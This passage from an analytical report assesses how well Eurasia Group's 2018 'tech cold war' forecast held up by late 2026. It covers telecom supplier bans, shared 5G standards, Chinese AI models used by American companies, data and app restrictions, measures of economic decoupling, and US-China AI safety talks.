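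Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has long criticised Huawei, rejects the claim that restrictions made 5G slower and more expensive. But the chief executives of 17 European operators say that removing equipment that already works could use up the money they need for 5G and 6G, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). In early 2026, about 30 European networks still got between 35% and 100% of their radio equipment from high-risk suppliers, according to Strand Consult (2026).

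### Why there is still one standard

The forecast of noninteroperable systems has not come true for mobile networks. A phone that works on Huawei equipment in Shenzhen also works on Ericsson equipment in Sydney, because both companies follow the same standard for how phones and networks exchange signals. The standard comes from 3GPP, an international partnership of standards bodies. Any company can build equipment that follows it, so banning Huawei's equipment does not change the standard. Huawei also helped write it, so an Ericsson base station may use methods that Huawei has patented.

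Suppliers that share a standard can still be hard to replace. The link between an antenna and the unit that processes its signals often works only with one company's products. Early 5G networks also relied on the operator's existing 4G equipment, so an operator that wanted a new 5G supplier often had to replace much of its 4G network too.

To create a separate mobile standard, some countries would have to write their own specifications and persuade phone and network makers to support them. China did this for 3G with TD-SCDMA. China later joined the rest of the world on 4G, since a common standard lets manufacturers sell the same product to billions of people.

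The US government nearly damaged this arrangement by accident. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American engineers did not know whether they could legally discuss technology with Huawei's staff at standards meetings. BIS changed the rule in 2020 to allow these discussions. In 2021, a GSMA official said 5G standards were unlikely to split, according to the South China Morning Post's *5G global standards won’t split despite scrutiny of Chinese telecoms gear makers*.

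The United States and China still work together on 6G. The standards partnership 3GPP held working group meetings in the Chinese city of Dalian in May 2026 (Ofinno, 2026), and its next radio meeting opens in Boston on 7 December (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *NGMN Addresses Multi-RAT Spectrum Sharing Ahead of 3GPP RAN#114 Meeting*, 2026). A Chinese vice minister has called for a "unified global 6G standard" (Schindler, *6G split talk underlines risky work of standards-setting*, 2024). The American chip designer Qualcomm works with Chinese institutes towards the same goal (Fierce Network, *Qualcomm keeps China in its 6G sights*).

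The market could still split in two. Groenewegen-Lau argues in *Fragmenting technology* that the United States and other governments do not want another global standard that helps Huawei and ZTE win a large share of the market. The EU's January proposal would also have barred suppliers from designated countries from European standardisation, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). European companies and Huawei might then have had to write specifications separately. Dropping the designation of countries makes this less likely, though much depends on how the final law treats individual companies.

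### AI systems and cloud services

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems, including chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The aim was to make other countries depend on American rather than Chinese technology. In 2018 Eurasia Group had expected a similar dependence among governments that bought foreign security equipment.

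Huawei has not been able to offer much of an alternative in chips. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that it had offered only small batches of its Ascend AI chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand. Most of its limited output goes to Chinese customers. Washington also discouraged buyers in May 2025, when BIS warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls, though BIS soon softened the wording.

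A Malaysian deputy minister announced that month that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips for a national AI project, but her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Malaysia still uses both Chinese and Western technology. Ericsson built one of its two 5G networks, and the other uses equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The country also hosts many data centres full of Nvidia chips.

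The United Arab Emirates has divided its purchases by type of technology. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to give up Chinese hardware to gain access to American technology, and received $1.5 billion from Microsoft in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy advanced chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. But both of the country's mobile operators have bought 5G equipment from Huawei. Spain also uses a mix of suppliers. The Next Web reports that Telefónica renewed a contract for Huawei to supply its 5G core until 2030, while a rival operator chose Ericsson.

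Australia has largely chosen the American side. Besides its 5G ban, it hired Amazon in 2024 to build a cloud service for its most secret data, and in 2025 it banned DeepSeek's products from government devices. Australians can still buy Chinese phones and use TikTok, so the choice affects the government and critical infrastructure more than consumers.

American companies dominate cloud services outside China. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had more than 60% of the world market, including China, in 2025. Huawei and Alibaba sell cloud services in Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, but on a much smaller scale.

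### Chinese models in American companies

Open-weight models are the clearest case of technology crossing the US-China divide. Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Over the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17% of downloads and American developers' for about 16%. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because automated systems may download a model repeatedly, while a company can download it once and serve millions of people.

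OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many AI models, measured use more directly in a study with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The share of OpenRouter's text processed by Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to try new models, so the share in ordinary businesses is probably lower.

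Known American users of Chinese AI models include Airbnb and the coding company Cursor. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service system relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because the model was good, fast and cheap. In March 2026 Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot.

Companies that download Chinese AI models are less dependent on China than a telecom operator whose network uses Huawei equipment. They can run the model on American chips, modify it, and keep using it even if the Chinese developer stops releasing new ones. They still take on any flaws or political bias from its training, and may need to switch to another model if they want a better one later.

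Chinese chatbots are different because users' questions go to the Chinese company. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the chatbot market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but only a small share in North America and most of Europe. This pattern looks more like the political division Eurasia Group imagined.

### Data and apps

Governments have divided personal data and consumer software much more sharply than technical standards. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counted 100 data-localisation measures in 40 countries by early 2023. These measures required companies to store certain data inside the country, and more than two-thirds also stopped the data from leaving. Apple, for example, moved Chinese customers' iCloud data to a state-backed company in Guizhou in 2018, though the customers kept the same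 phones and service.

China relaxed some of its rules on sending data abroad in March 2024, exempting many routine business transfers from security review. But since April 2025 the United States has barred or restricted transfers of large sets of sensitive data, such as Americans' genetic and location records, to China, Russia and four other countries.

India went furthest against Chinese apps. On 29 June 2020, two weeks after 20 Indian soldiers died in a border clash with China, it banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, which had about 200 million Indian users. By the end of the year it had banned 267. YouTube and Instagram launched similar short-video services and took over much of TikTok's audience, so the ban helped American companies in this market.

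In 2024 the US Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or face a ban. In January 2026 TikTok transferred control of American users' data and the algorithm that selects their videos to a new joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture retrains the algorithm on American data, but users can still watch videos from abroad, and ByteDance still runs the advertising and shopping businesses.

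Eurasia Group warned that national antivirus companies would be poor at stopping viruses that cross borders. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans, and from that September the company could no longer send them updates. Officials feared that Moscow could use the software to spy or to install malicious code. The ban also meant Kaspersky would see fewer attacks on American computers. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli companies. These restrictions fit Eurasia Group's description of separate national markets, but they also involve Russia and Israel, so the division is not simply between the United States and China.

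### How much decoupling can economists measure?

*Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (2024), by Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, compares how often American and Chinese patents cite each other with how often they cite patents from their own country. It found that the two countries' technologies became steadily more integrated over the first two decades of the century. China's dependence on American inventions rose in the first decade and fell in the second. Patents take years to appear and collect citations, so the study offers little evidence about the effects of the 2022 export controls.

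In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Robert Flynn and colleagues compared the careers and citations of Chinese and other researchers before and after US-China relations worsened, and found an earlier split in science. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. Researchers in China also cited American work less, while Americans cited Chinese work as much as before. If those trends have continued, the United States is losing talent that Bremmer and Kupchan counted among its main advantages.

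Trade data show a modest division. *Changing Global Linkages* (2025), by Gita Gopinath and colleagues, compares trade within and between American-leaning, Chinese-leaning and non-aligned groups of countries before and after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Trade between the American-leaning and Chinese-leaning groups fell by about 12% relative to trade within them, and new foreign investment fell by about 20% on the same basis. Non-aligned countries took over some of the trade as intermediaries. The figures cover all goods, and the war explains part of the change, so they are at best an indirect measure of the technology rivalry.

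The estimated cost of a split depends on how complete it is assumed to be. In *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (2021), Diego Cerdeiro and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated that severe barriers to high-technology trade, along with a slower spread of knowledge between countries, would cost many economies around 5% of GDP. The actual loss is probably much smaller, since most countries still buy from both the United States and China.

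Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. Adjusted for movements in the wider market, the suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5%, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value. The suppliers also ended relationships with Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the researchers found no sign that they made up the loss by selling more at home or to friendly countries.

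## How good a forecast was it?

Bremmer and Kupchan correctly predicted the direction of the rivalry but were wrong about who would drive it. Most of their checkable statements have proved correct, though many described things that were already happening. Their clearest mistake was at the end of the report, where they played down the Trump White House just before it began a trade war with China and shut down ZTE.

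### What makes a forecast scorable

To score a forecast, a reader needs to know what the forecaster expected to happen, by when, and how likely they thought it was. The event must also be defined clearly enough that people with different politics would agree on whether it happened.

The odds for Theresa May in *Top Risks 2018* meet this standard, and she was still prime minister in December. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the result, counting 1 for what happened and 0 for what did not. For her survival, a replacement and early elections, in that order, it gives:

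(0.55 − 1)² + (0.30 − 0)² + (0.15 − 0)² = 0.315

Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gave the three outcomes equal chances would have scored 0.667. One good score proves little, but an average over dozens of forecasts would show whether the firm does better than guessing.

Nobody can score the tech cold war forecast this way, because Bremmer and Kupchan didn't give it a probability. Only their claim about global markets has a clear deadline, and elsewhere they used phrases like "could well", which readers interpret very differently. In 1951, for example, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

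### The forecast at two dates

| Statement | End of 2018 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology tensions would matter for global markets in 2018 | Borne out | Borne out (2018 only) |
| The race in AI and supercomputing would be close | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
| Beijing would control its technology companies more than Washington would | Borne out | Borne out |
| Other countries would have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
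| Purchases of security equipment would create lasting political ties | Too vague to judge | Too vague to judge |
| Chinese products would improve while buyers questioned their security | Borne out | Borne out |
| China, Russia and others would tighten cyber and data laws and try to rely less on Western technology | Borne out | Borne out |
| The United States would take a harder line on foreign investment | Borne out | Borne out |
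| Quasi-monopolies would form in separate spheres of influence | Not borne out | Partly borne out |
| Cybersecurity would get worse and innovation harder | Too vague to judge | Too vague to judge |

Several of these marks could be one step higher or lower, because Bremmer and Kupchan set no thresholds. The mark for the claim about markets is fairly secure. ZTE's Hong Kong shares lost about 40% in a day when trading resumed in June 2018, and shares fell around the world that December after Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at the request of the United States.

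The forecast about the technology race gets the same mark for 2018 and 2026, but for different reasons. In November 2018 China had 227 of the 500 most powerful supercomputers and the United States had 109, but the two fastest were American. The supercomputer race was therefore close, and there was no agreed way to measure who led in AI. By 2026 the two countries' best AI models were only months apart, but the United States was far ahead in chips.

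In 2018, Beijing clearly had more control over its companies than Washington had over American ones. Chinese regulators stopped approving new video games for about nine months, at great cost to Tencent, while Google decided not to renew a Pentagon AI contract after its employees protested. The difference has since narrowed. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025, and Eurasia Group (2026) ranked "state capitalism with American characteristics" sixth among that year's risks.

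No statement is marked "not borne out" as of December 2026, but this is less impressive because most of them give a direction without a size. Even modest friction over nearly nine years would have satisfied them.

### How much credit does it deserve?

The forecast was well timed. Bremmer and Kupchan published it three and a half months before BIS cut ZTE off from American suppliers, six months before the first American tariffs aimed specifically at China, and almost eight months before Australia's 5G ban. They ranked the subject above the Iran nuclear deal and the renegotiation of NAFTA, which were getting far more attention. Their best prediction was probably that the United States and China would compete over other countries. Few governments had restricted Chinese network equipment in January 2018, but India and much of Europe, which the forecast named, later did.

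But someone who assumed that the trends of 2017 would continue would also have got most of the "borne out" rows right. American officials were already blocking Chinese acquisitions, and China's cybersecurity law had been in force since June 2017. Other forecasters saw the same things. McKinsey noted in *What can we expect in China in 2018?* that Chinese companies had fewer opportunities to invest abroad, and warned of "damaging discontinuities in trade and investment".

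The forecast's terms were also vague. "Cold war" can describe anything from a few lost contracts to a complete split. Fortune (2018) reported that on publication day Bremmer predicted "a much greater fragmentation of the global marketplace" because governments were becoming more interventionist. He did not say how much fragmentation would make the forecast correct.

Stratfor, a rival American forecasting firm, made more specific predictions in its *2018 Annual Forecast*, published on 26 December 2017, a week before Eurasia Group's. It expected tariffs on steel and aluminium, and American action against China under the Section 301 investigation. It also expected China to offer reforms but fail to avoid tariffs. All of this happened. In a review at the end of 2018, Stratfor said it had not foreseen that the two countries would keep retaliating until they were in a trade war.

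Stratfor had also predicted a backlash in rich countries against Chinese technology exports and investment. It gave itself credit because five countries, including Britain and Germany, had "restricted or banned" Huawei in 2018. This was generous, since in January 2020 the British government was still willing to let Huawei into its 5G network.

For 2018 alone, Stratfor's forecast was better. It named the legal tools Washington would use, so readers could check it, and it expected the US government to attack. Stratfor also updates its forecasts every quarter, and by the spring it was warning that US-China tension would "spike", according to Financial Sense's *2018 second quarter forecast*. Eurasia Group's forecast was more useful over a longer period because it covered the contest over AI, standards and other countries' networks, which outlasted the first round of tariffs.

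### The White House as a red herring

Bremmer and Kupchan dismissed the White House as a red herring, judging Trump's power mainly by the laws he could pass. They compared his 2,389 tweets with the 94 bills he had signed, and cited his tiny Senate majority, divisions among House Republicans and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia.

Despite these obstacles, Trump did not need new laws to confront China. Congress had given presidents wide powers over tariffs in 1962 and 1974, and BIS was already running export controls under emergency powers. In March 2018 Trump blocked a $117 billion bid for the American chip designer Qualcomm by Broadcom, then based in Singapore. His officials feared that a weakened Qualcomm would let Huawei lead in 5G. By the end of September he had put new tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods.

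At least one of Trump's tweets became policy, although Bremmer told Carnegie Council that the tweets were "almost as meaningless as sports" and told CBS News that they affected the world economy less than people thought. On 13 May 2018 Trump tweeted that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. BIS lifted the ban two months later.

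Bremmer and Kupchan made a similar mistake about Iran. They thought the nuclear deal would probably survive 2018 and that, if it failed, Iran was more likely to leave than the United States. Trump withdrew in May, again acting without Congress. Stratfor had also expected the deal to survive.

The red herring is partly defensible. It covered only one year and allowed for some executive orders. Bremmer also distinguished the president from his administration, which he said "matters a lot more", and officials such as Lighthizer did much of the work on China. President Biden then kept most of the measures and added the much broader chip controls of 2022, so the conflict did not depend on Trump. But the government's role also counts against Bremmer's description of the contest as one between Silicon Valley and Beijing, because under both presidents the US government was a main party to the conflict,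 often against the wishes of American chip companies.

Bremmer's deeper error was to think that the two countries' technology industries were separate. He told Carnegie Council that the two economies were "completely interlinked", so both countries would suffer if they fought, but that in technology "we are not interlinked". ZTE's collapse four months later showed how closely linked the two technology industries were. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general mechanism in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks often depend on a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can cut its rivals off. American chip-making tools and Chinese rare-earth processing are examples. Bremmer and Kupchan thought separation would come from each side building its own systems. In practice, each government used the other's dependence against it, which gave both a much stronger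 reason to separate.

### How the authors revised the idea

In *Risk 6*, Bremmer and Kupchan (2019) followed the forecast of a tech cold war with one of an "innovation winter", a politically driven fall in the money and talent available for new technology. They expected it to start hurting markets in 2019 and questioned technology companies' high share prices. That was one of their more testable claims, and it failed. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, rose by 35% that year. More evidence supports their warning that visa restrictions would reduce the flow of Chinese talent to the United States.

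In January 2020, Eurasia Group moved the subject up to second place in its list of risks and renamed it "the Great Decoupling". In *Risk 2*, Bremmer and Kupchan (2020) expected the split to spread from chips, cloud computing and 5G to media, entertainment and academic research. They asked where a "virtual Berlin Wall" would go up and which side countries would choose. They now also recognized the importance of export controls, and wrote that both governments were willing to "weaponize" trade and supply chains. In March they added that the coronavirus was extending decoupling to manufacturing and services.

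This bolder version has proved less accurate than the original. Trade in goods between the two countries reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022. Bremmer and Kupchan had expected Taiwan to become more important to China as a source of advanced chips free of American control, but within months BIS stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei. They also listed eastern Europe among the regions where the shift towards China would be clearest, although Poland, Romania and Estonia had all signed 5G security declarations with Washington the year before.

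Eurasia Group changed direction two years later, when its *Red Herrings* (2022) dismissed the idea of a new Cold War as "wrong." It cited about $560 billion in annual goods trade, complex supply chains and European reluctance to take part. The firm still thought the technology sector was fragmenting, but said the two economies were becoming more integrated overall. Bremmer said economic interdependence was "doing more of the driving" than nationalism, according to GZERO Media's *2022 Top Risks* (2022). In October 2022, BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to the whole of China. The firm's dismissal of a new Cold War was therefore a fair guide to trade that year but a poor one to technology.

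By 2025 Eurasia Group was alarmed again. Its *Top Risks 2025* (2025) compared the period with the 1930s and the early Cold War. The third risk it listed was a "US-China breakdown", in which Trump's return would cause an "unmanaged decoupling". It called technology policy "the true frontline".

Bremmer and Kupchan (2026) were calmer in the 2026 edition, writing that there was "not (yet, at least) a second Cold War" and listing conflict between the two countries as a red herring. They predicted at least a year of relative stability, with occasional disputes over technology that the two leaders would settle, while "strategic decoupling" continued. Trump and Xi kept meeting, but Washington tightened its chip controls in November. Bremmer and Kupchan also listed spheres of influence as a red herring. In 2018 they had expected companies to dominate "their respective spheres of influence", but in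 2026 they argued that competition over data, platforms and AI "doesn't respect the borders" that spheres need.

The authors' view of the overall US-China relationship has changed with the previous year's news, from alarm after the Huawei ban to calm after the truce of late 2025, but in every one of these editions they expected the two countries' technology sectors to keep separating.

### The firm's own reviews

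Bremmer and his colleague Willis Sparks looked back on the 2018 list that December in a video titled *Top Risks 2018: how did we do?* Eurasia Group's page for it has no written grades. Later reviews came from GZERO Media, which Eurasia Group owns.

GZERO Media's *Reviewing the Top Risks of 2020* said the pandemic had sharpened the US-China clash that Bremmer and Kupchan foresaw, and picked a Middle East forecast as the most likely major miss. Its writer disclosed working for Bremmer and having worked on these reports for 16 years. GZERO Media's *A look back at "Top Risks 2022"*, by a writer who had contributed for 18 years, judged that the 2022 report was right to call a Cold War a red herring. One reason it gave was that Russia's failures in Ukraine had made Beijing more cautious, which Bremmer and Kupchan had not foreseen. It did not mention the October chip controls, the strongest evidence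 against that judgment.

GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* gives the harshest verdict, calling the predicted US-China breakdown that year's "least accurate prediction". China's restrictions on critical minerals persuaded Trump that a complete break would be too damaging, and both sides began to manage the dispute. Bremmer and Kupchan correctly said that China would hit back harder than before, but they did not foresee that this could lead to a truce.

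A reviewer who works for the forecaster has a reason to grade generously. The 2025 review shows that GZERO's writers can be tough, but they still choose what counts as success, and outsiders cannot easily check their grades because the forecasts don't include probabilities.

### Is "cold war" the right name?

Hass and Balin's *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* described "near-daily invocations of the Cold War" during Trump's first term. Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the comparison fits.

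Niall Ferguson of the Hoover Institution argued in December 2019 that a second cold war had already begun, and treated the fight over Huawei as part of it. Hal Brands and John Lewis Gaddis were more cautious in *The New Cold War* (2021). They thought the rivalry was a cold war, meaning a long struggle between great powers short of open fighting, but not a repeat of the Cold War with the Soviet Union.

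Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University, disagreed in *There Will Not Be a New Cold War* (2021). He argued that the original Cold War combined a worldwide ideological struggle, separate economic blocs and opposing alliances, and that the US-China rivalry lacked this combination. Joseph Nye of Harvard called the analogy lazy and dangerous, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union never depended on each other economically as the United States and China do. US-Soviet trade never exceeded a few billion dollars a year.

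The cold war analogy works better for advanced technology than for the relationship as a whole. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used a committee, CoCom, to keep sensitive technology from communist countries. Today's chip controls have a similar purpose, and Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in restricting chip-making equipment in 2023. Australia, Britain and the United States have also worked together on military AI and quantum technology under their AUKUS pact since 2021. But China was one of the largest customers for the chips and machines that the United States restricted, while CoCom's targets bought little from the West.

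Bremmer himself told Carnegie Council in 2018 that the tech cold war differed from the original Cold War, when Soviet and American technology had belonged to the military and its suppliers, because AI came from ordinary companies. He said this might change in 20 years but doubted that the Americans could manage it. The change took about seven years, with the Pentagon awarding AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

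The two governments have also begun to talk about the dangers of AI. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on its risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese government's text still uses "AI". The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

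Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, where Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This went further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). BIS's rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect the same week.

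These talks do not settle whether "cold war" is the right name, since rivals often need such channels most when trust is lowest. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Cold War went on for more than 25 years. The better evidence against the analogy is that American companies run Chinese AI models and Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips.
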